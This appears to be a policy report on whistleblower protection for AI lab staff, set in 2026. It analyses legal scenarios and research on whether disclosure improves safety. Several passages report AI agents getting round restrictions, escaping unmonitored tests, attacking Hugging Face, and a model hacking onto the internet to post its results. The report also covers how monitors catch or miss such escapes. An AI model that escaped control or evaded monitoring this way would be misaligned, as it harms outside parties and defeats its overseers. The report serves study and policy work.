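| White House Accord | Nobody by law | No legal right to report | None | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 |

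## Would someone who reported unmonitored model tests be protected?

Take an invented worker at a large AI company in San Francisco. She believes that her colleagues are testing powerful unreleased models as agents, in experiments that nobody monitors properly. Nothing has gone wrong so far. She tells someone, and a month later the company dismisses her. Her legal position depends on what her job is and whom she told, so there are five versions of the story:

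- (a) A safety engineer emails an executive.
- (b) The same engineer writes to California's attorney general.
- (c) A software engineer outside the safety team writes to the attorney general.
- (d) A contractor who runs the tests writes to the attorney general.
- (e) The safety engineer gives the emails to a newspaper.

In each version, a lawyer would ask whether the law covers the person reporting, the subject of her report and its recipient, what she had to believe to be protected, and what she could recover. No court is known to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower provisions, so some of the answers for California are predictions.

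### California: has the company broken a promise?

In California, whether an employee is protected depends largely on what they report. If the company's published framework promises to monitor every test in which its strongest models use tools, an unmonitored test violates SB 53, and any employee is protected in reporting it as a breach of law. Without that promise, unmonitored tests may be dangerous but legal. Only a covered employee is protected in reporting a danger, and only if it could reach the Act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

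The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold, so an employee who had predicted it exactly would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the same gap in monitoring could lead to something much worse. That has been easier to argue since July, because employees can now point to a real escape.

The safety engineer who emails an executive is almost certainly a covered employee, so she can report either a breach or a danger. She can report a breach to anyone with authority over her, or to any colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If she reports a danger to a colleague without authority over her, that colleague must also be a covered employee, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An email about a danger to the head of another division might therefore not qualify if that person is not a covered employee.

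The company could argue that raising alarms was part of the employee's job. California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) rules out that defence for reports of legal violations. SB 53's section on dangers has no equivalent wording, but it protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks, so allowing the defence would leave almost no one protected.

The company could also argue that she told the executive nothing new, since he had approved the tests himself. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023). A nightclub owner had dismissed a bartender after she complained to him that he owed her wages for three shifts, and a lower court decided that telling a wrongdoer about his own wrongdoing was not a disclosure. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a report can be a disclosure even if the recipient already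 knows, relying partly on an earlier ruling that protects the second employee to report a problem as well as the first. The case interprets section 1102.5, but SB 53 also protects "disclosing" information, and a court would probably read the word the same way.

Her email would not have to name a law. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a California appeals court allowed a claim by a prosecutor who had not told his superiors which law he thought they were breaking. She would still have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe a law had been broken. This could matter for emails like the real ones of 2026, which complained only of poor monitoring, according to the Times.

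Writing to the attorney general is the safest choice for the safety engineer, because he can receive reports of both violations of law and dangers. The main risk is in the documents she encloses. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches trade-secret confidentiality. The federal trade-secret immunity covers only suspected violations of law, so if she reported a lawful danger, SB 53 might bar the company from dismissing her but leave it free to sue her over the documents. No court has decided how these rules fit together. A letter that describes the missing monitoring but not how the model was trained would avoid most of the problem.

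The software engineer has the same right as the safety engineer to report a breach of a large developer's framework. Winshell (2025) emphasises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, but "illusion" is too strong, because the law lets every employee of a large developer report such breaches. The word fits the software engineer's situation better if the framework doesn't mention monitoring, because she would then have to argue that she is a covered employee. She would have a fair chance of succeeding if she maintains the sandbox, and almost none if she works on customer billing.

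Since November, someone who reports unmonitored testing could also argue that it is an unfair business practice, as the state alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI. If that is right, the report discloses a violation of law, whatever the company's framework promises. No court has accepted this theory yet, but the person reporting needs only reasonable cause to believe it.

California has invited more reports than its laws protect. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice encouraged anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack, or about "any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks", to get in touch. A software engineer who responded by describing a risk that broke no law might have no protection.

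### The contractor

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, so the contractor would have to persuade a court that she is an employee. California's test favours workers more than most. Under section 2775 of the Labor Code, a person who works for pay counts as an employee unless the hiring company proves three things: that it does not control how she works, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business of her own. The company would struggle to prove the second, because testing models is part of an AI lab's usual business.

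The company could reply that the code exempts some professional and business-to-business contracts from this test, and that the legislature deliberately left contractors out of SB 53. The contractor would answer that the legislature left out real contractors, not employees labelled as contractors. If she won, she could report a breach and, since she runs the tests, probably a danger too.

A tester who works for an outside firm is clearly that firm's employee. Section 1102.5 also applies to a "client employer", which roughly means a business that gets workers from a labour contractor to do its usual work on its premises. The tester could argue that the lab is a client employer, but the definition excludes professional staff who are exempt from overtime rules, which may include well-paid testers.

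### The federal bill

If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as drafted, the safety engineer and the software engineer would no longer be treated differently, because the bill covers every employee. The company's broken promise would also matter less, because the bill does not cover breaches of state law. Both engineers would probably have to report a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

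The safety engineer's first email might therefore come too early. If the executive replied that the tests had to keep up with a release date, she could report both the danger and his refusal in her next message, which would strengthen her claim. But Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one such as setting up a working group on monitoring while leaving the tests unchanged. They call the wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law, expect years of litigation over it, and want Congress to delete it.

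She may not have to prove a danger to the public, because the bill also covers security lapses that could let someone acquire the technology "by theft or other means". If unmonitored agents could copy a model's weights to an outside server, she could report the missing monitoring as such a lapse. But she might not have the technical facts to show that agents could do this.

It is unclear whether the bill would protect her for writing to California's attorney general. In the U.S. Congress text, "the Attorney General" presumably means the federal one. The bill also lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", omitting the word "Federal" that appears at the same point in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so a court might include state agencies. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state attorneys general by name, which suggests they don't think the current wording is safe to rely on. She could avoid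 the doubt by also sending the letter to the US Department of Justice.

The bill would protect the contractor better than California law does if the lab paid her directly. If a testing firm employed her, the ban on retaliation might not apply to the lab. Emailing an executive at the lab would also be risky, because the bill protects internal reports to people at the worker's own employer.

The bill would usually pay more than California law. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose the dismissed engineer earns that much, half in salary and half in shares, and is out of work for a year:

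| | Salary only | Salary and shares |
|---|---|---|
| California: lost pay plus the maximum $10,000 penalty | $288,500 | $567,000 |
| Federal bill: double back pay | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |

She could also recover legal fees under either law, and perhaps other damages. It is unclear whether she could recover the value of the shares, because a court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages, though other courts have allowed workers to recover lost equity as damages. Unlike the bill, California law lets her ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. LawAI reads the law as giving the software engineer this option too, if she reported a breach.

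### The same worker in Europe

If she worked in the company's Dublin or Paris office instead, the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover everyone in this example, but only for reports of a breach. That includes a breach that hasn't happened yet, if the person reporting it reasonably suspects that it is very likely.

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing makes a breach hard to establish. If the lab is preparing the model for sale in Europe, she could argue that the tests belong to the risk assessment that the Act requires for the most capable models. There is no known ruling on the question, but she could be wrong about the AI Act and still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the directive covered it.

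National laws can go further than the EU whistleblowing directive. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, and French law covers threats to the general interest, so a worker in either country may be protected even if the tests broke no law. Germany's 2023 law mostly covers legal breaches.

Someone who reports inside the company should use its official channel, because an email to an executive may not count as a protected report in every country. Compensation also varies by country. In Ireland, a court or tribunal can award a dismissed whistleblower up to five years' pay.

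### Giving the emails to a newspaper

None of the American laws in this example would protect the engineer for going to the press, even if the company had broken a promise of monitoring in its framework. The constitutional right to free speech would not protect her either, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

The closest precedent involves two Boeing auditors who complained to managers in 2007 about the company's checks on its financial computer systems, and later gave information to a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer. Boeing found them by monitoring their work computers and email, and dismissed them for releasing company information. They sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a federal agency, and argued that a newspaper story might do that.

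Silverman (2011) rejected this argument in *Tides v. The Boeing Co*, writing for a federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California. If a leak counted because an official might read about it, he reasoned, the law's list of recipients would be pointless. The AI bill has a very similar list but lacks the words about causing information to be provided, so the engineer's argument would be even weaker than the auditors'. The court left open whether a separate clause on assisting legal proceedings could protect a leak. The AI bill protects assistance to investigations, so a lawyer might try that argument, but it would be unlikely to succeed.

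The result would be different for a federal employee who tested the same models for the government. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" of a substantial and specific danger, and courts have read those words to include disclosures to the press, unless a law specifically forbids the disclosure. Congress could give lab employees the same protection. Gitau and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that would protect employees who go public if official reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent.

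A leak can also weaken the engineer's case over her earlier, protected email, because the company will argue that it dismissed her for the leak. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but a written ban on leaks that it had enforced against others might be enough. She would have a better chance if the company's messages showed that it feared she would go to the authorities next, because section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against anyone the employer believes "may disclose" a breach to an agency.

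A leak made the warnings about monitoring public in 2026. Constantin reports that Congressman Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats later wrote that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar had not mentioned the warnings. Their letter cited the New York Times as its source for the warnings. The federal bill would protect an employee who sent such emails directly to Casar's office, as long as the emails showed a bad response to a substantial danger. California's general law might also protect her if they showed a breach, since a congressional office may count as part of a government agency. Neither would protect her if she sent the emails to the Times.

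In Europe, an employee who reported unmonitored model tests might be protected, depending on whom she told and in what order. If she emailed an executive in March, got a refusal and went to a newspaper in April without first telling the authorities, she would need one of the exceptions in the EU Whistleblower Directive, such as an imminent danger to the public. If she instead wrote to the AI Office in March and it had taken no appropriate action by the end of June, she could probably go to the newspaper with protection, provided she was reporting a legal breach or her country's law also covers dangers.

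### The results

The first two columns apply California law as of 5 December 2026. The federal bill has not passed. All answers assume the worker's belief was reasonable.

| Version | California, if the framework promised monitoring | California, if it did not | Federal bill, if passed | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Safety engineer emails an executive | Yes | Yes, if she foresaw a catastrophic risk and chose the right executive | Yes, once the company has responded badly | Yes for a breach, most clearly through the official channel; danger alone depends on the country |
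| (b) Safety engineer writes to the attorney general | Yes | Yes, if she foresaw a catastrophic risk | Unsettled for a state attorney general; yes for the federal one, after a bad response | Yes for a breach reported to the authorities; danger alone depends on the country |
| (c) Software engineer writes to the attorney general | Yes | Unsettled: she must be a covered employee or rely on the theory in the state's lawsuit | Same as (b) | Same as (b) |
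| (d) Contractor writes to the attorney general | Unsettled: a court must treat her as an employee | Unsettled, for the same reason, and she must have foreseen a catastrophic risk | Same as (b) if the lab pays her; otherwise the lab may be free to retaliate | Same as (b) |
| (e) Safety engineer goes to a newspaper | No | No | No | Only if the authorities failed to act or an exception applies |
| Remedy if she wins | Lost pay, up to $10,000, legal fees, and a court order during the case | The same, though SB 53 does not mention lost pay | Her job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Set by national law |

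## Does disclosure make labs safer?

Most arguments for protecting whistleblowers depend on the assumption that disclosure does some good. A disclosure can make AI labs safer if the lab involved fixes the problem, if officials force it to, or if other labs become worried and check their own practices. It can also reveal secrets to a rival or make managers more guarded with their staff.

### The case for speaking out

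People inside a lab usually see a problem first. In one week of July 2026, OpenAI reported two cases of misconduct by its models, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that neither involved a version the public could use. One was the Hugging Face attack. In the other, an unreleased model that OpenAI had told to keep its test results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. Customers could not have warned Hugging Face, but some of OpenAI's staff had known since late May that agents were getting round their restrictions.

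Companies also depend on people who are hard to replace. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues that labs worry about what their staff think of them. If researchers decide they are working for "the bad guys", the company will struggle to keep them and to hire others. Many staff also sincerely want to do the right thing, he says, so a public objection wins support inside the company. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements supports his argument. The company dropped its threat to cancel former employees' shares in 2024, within a week of the first news story and before any court or regulator had ordered it to.

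Staff influence does not always favour safety, though. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which brought back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed for lack of candour.

Wiblin also argues that AI is moving too fast to wait for legislation, so safety has to depend partly on public and expert outrage. One of his examples is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which he complains the company promoted privately, making it hard for anyone to object. After the draft leaked in October and critics attacked it, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Wiblin says the proposed changes still would not let a state halt a dangerous model, the power he most wants states to have. The leak won a partial concession within weeks, whereas Congress has had Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill since May 2025. But the leaker may have worked in a congressional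 office rather than at Anthropic.

### The case for caution

A disclosure can worsen the danger it describes. The Information's September story about OpenAI's Astra model was a useful warning to anyone who worries about monitoring, but it also tipped off rival labs that the technique behind the model works. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed thought the story had hurt their campaign for limits.

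Security details pose a similar problem, because a news story about an unguarded server can help attackers until the company secures the server. Confidential reports to officials avoid most of this risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom appointed, says that a clear process for reporting safely can serve accountability while protecting trade secrets and security. So the objection applies mainly to leaks to the press.

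A less visible harm is that managers may respond to leaks by no longer writing things down, or by sharing them with fewer people. Suppose engineers at a lab raise 200 safety problems a year in internal chat, and colleagues who read about them fix 120. A leak then forces the company to fix five more, but managers close some of the channels and colleagues fix 12 fewer. The lab now fixes seven fewer problems overall. These figures are invented, and the leak would still be worthwhile if its five problems were much more serious than the 12 left unfixed. Nobody has measured how much less openly a lab's staff communicate after a leak. But early signs of the Hugging Face attack did not reach the leaders who could have acted, and tighter secrecy would make such failures more likely.

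The size of this harm depends partly on how the company responds. The leak to The Information may have made OpenAI's staff more guarded, but the requests to unlock personal phones and the dismissals that followed probably frightened them more.

Outsiders also struggle to check anonymous claims, and may exaggerate them. The day after Axios published Mills's story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, her follow-up, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), quoted Senator Brian Schatz as saying that the alarm was "nearly universal". But some of the original story's sources thought the problem was fixable, and the story left out the details an official would need to test their claims.

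Even well-resourced agencies have to sift through many tips. In the first ten years of its reward programme, the SEC received more than 52,000 tips and paid awards to 214 people, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. Many of the other tips may have been true but minor, so these figures do not show how many were false. The volume does suggest that reports could quickly overwhelm an office with only a few AI experts.

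Finally, a worker may present a difference of opinion as misconduct. A researcher who thinks a test needs two more weeks can honestly describe a manager who thinks one is enough as reckless. Figures from ordinary companies offer only limited reassurance, because an investigator can confirm a threat in a warehouse more easily than a forecast about a model. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) reports that companies substantiated 83% of internal reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property, the highest rate for any type of risk, but NAVEX sells reporting systems.

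### What happened in other industries

No study has measured whether disclosures make AI labs safer. Studies of fraud and workplace injuries are the best substitute, and they mostly favour disclosure.

In a 2009 version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. People with inside information were more likely to detect a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave larger cases more weight. The media's share then rose to 24%.

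The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Hugging Face noticed the attack on itself, outside researchers found the German wiki, and Anthropic found its own break-ins. Insiders revealed that executives had dismissed a warning about monitoring and that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. But journalists and analysts looking for fraud can use published accounts and share prices. Internal use of a model produces no such public record, so employees may be the only source for near misses. Dyck and colleagues also could not count frauds that nobody exposed.

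"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010) found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections led employees to expose more frauds. Of the employees who came forward by name, 82% said their employers had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs.

The effect of a complaint on a company is harder to establish, because companies that attract complaints differ from others. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde compared companies that had faced allegations with a control group. The accused companies reduced misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance for at least two years after the year of the allegation. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that the sample was 317 public companies where an employee had complained to the government of retaliation between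 2003 and 2010. The sample therefore leaves out whistleblowers whose employers treated them well. Some of the companies might have improved anyway, because a company caught at its worst has plenty of room to get better. Researchers can compare companies' accounting records years later, but no similar public record exists of how AI labs run their tests.

Whistleblowing can deter misconduct far beyond the company exposed. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) estimates that $1.9 billion in settlements from whistleblower lawsuits over false claims saved Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, nearly $19 billion. He studied only successful lawsuits, so the average return is probably lower. The deterrent was also the threat of large settlements, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Whistleblowers may also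 strengthen enforcement. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers led to higher fines and longer prison sentences, and that regulators started proceedings sooner, though stronger cases may simply attract more whistleblowers.

The research that bears most directly on safety is about dismissal law. Between 1970 and 1990, the number of American states whose courts let workers sue over a dismissal that violated public policy, such as one for whistleblowing, rose from one to 42. States adopted this rule at different times, so *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) could compare injuries in states with and without it. The paper found that the rule reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13%, starting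 the year after adoption. Protections passed by legislatures had weaker effects, and worked better where employers faced larger penalties.

This is good news for lab employees in California, whose courts adopted the rule first, and it suggests that a $10,000 fine for retaliation will do little. But the comparison is limited, because the effect was considerably larger where workers had a union to help them, and lab researchers seldom have one. Injuries are also common and often threaten the workers who report hazards, whereas a catastrophe caused by a model would be rare and would mostly hurt people outside the lab.

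*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, a newer study by Bozos and colleagues, finds a similar effect from anti-SLAPP laws, which help people defeat lawsuits meant to silence them. Injury rates fell at workplaces in states that adopted such laws, compared with the same company's workplaces elsewhere, and fell further where the law was stronger. Comparing sites within one company rules out many differences in management. The finding matters to AI because fear of a trade-secret lawsuit can silence people even when their jobs are safe.

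Internal complaints are also associated with better outcomes for companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. Stubben and Welch's earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), compared companies one standard deviation apart in how heavily staff used the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one with fairly heavy use. The companies with heavier use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They did not have more reports to regulators.

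This association may not be causal, since a well-run company might both welcome complaints and attract few lawsuits. There are too few leading AI labs to repeat the study on them. Still, it is a reason for boards to worry more about a hotline that receives few reports than one that receives many.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. In 80% of them the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and where its end date was known it had typically lasted about three years. At least 53% of the organisations had another whistleblower later, which suggests that one disclosure often did not fix their problems. However, most had more than 10,000 employees, and another case was likely at that size. The sample also contains only successful disclosures, so it does not show how often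 disclosure works. Three years of wrongdoing would be more worrying at an AI lab, because the lab could train several generations of models in that time.

### What changed after the disclosures of 2026

OpenAI started monitoring its tests properly after the attack on Hugging Face, several weeks before the public learned that staff had asked for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), published on 19 August, describes the wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some training. The New York Times revealed the employees' emails on 29 September. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, which may help explain why the company had not done it before. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said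 the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. After the slow shutdown in September, the company also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

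OpenAI attributes these changes to the Hugging Face attack. The dates support its account, although a company would rather credit an accident than employees it had ignored. The November post came two days after California sued the company, which may have affected when OpenAI published it, but many of the measures date from August. The earlier emails may also have helped, if engineers who had already argued for monitoring knew what to build once they got permission, but outsiders cannot see whether this happened.

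Disclosure had more effect on what outsiders knew and demanded. The Times's story revealed that staff had warned about the accident beforehand. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit cites 80 incidents and a culture that puts fast development ahead of safety. The claim about culture resembles the executives' reply about the release date, but the state was running its own investigation and may have other evidence.

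Jacob Coxon's resignation on 9 September is the best candidate for a disclosure that changed a lab's practice. Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman followed on 12 September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) attributes his promise to the details of the Hugging Face attack and to public alarm about catastrophic risk. Coxon caused much of that alarm but had little to do with the details of the attack.

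The table gives the likeliest cause of each main change. Most had more than one.

| Month in 2026 | What changed | What came shortly before | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic searched its past hacking tests and found three break-ins | OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's announcement |
| August | OpenAI paused some training and extended monitoring | Hugging Face attack | The incident |
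| September | Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators wide access | METR's report on the attack; Coxon's resignation | Incident and disclosure together |
| September | OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days | A model reached the internet on 20 September | The incident |
| October | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft bill | The draft leaked | Disclosure, perhaps not by an insider |
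| November | OpenAI published its new safety requirements | California's lawsuit | Mostly the July and September incidents |

The incidents prompted the first demands in Congress. By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped, and had called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Coxon's warning increased the alarm. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Three days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the two parties still had no agreement.

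The November story about unreleased models had a similar reception. Mills reports that Senator Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described an uphill battle for legislation, with President Trump encouraging companies to police themselves. The insiders' disclosures have produced letters, hearings and promises, but no federal law. They may matter more when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

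### Auditors, incident reports and government testers

If other people could find the same problems, fewer employees would have to risk their careers to report them. Outside auditors are the most popular suggestion, and evidence from fraud cases supports it. After a new accounting standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%, according to Dyck and colleagues. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had also made people more alert by then, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

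AI auditors still need help from insiders. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who wants to complain about OpenAI therefore has much less to gain from approaching them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for such work.

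Better monitoring software would also reduce the need for somebody to speak up. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, the monitors it had improved with hindsight raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But monitors can't detect problems in a test that nobody has connected to them, which was the original complaint.

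Mandatory incident reports cover only accidents that the company has found and chooses to classify as reportable. If the company leaves one out, an insider may still have to reveal it, but can point to a clear breach of law.

Government testers can learn from testing a model that it is good at hacking, but not whether its developer monitors its agents overnight. A law that let any employee talk to testers without the company's permission would let them learn this from staff, though it would in effect be a whistleblower law. At American nuclear plants, federal law already protects workers who take safety concerns to the government, and on-site inspectors can check conditions themselves.
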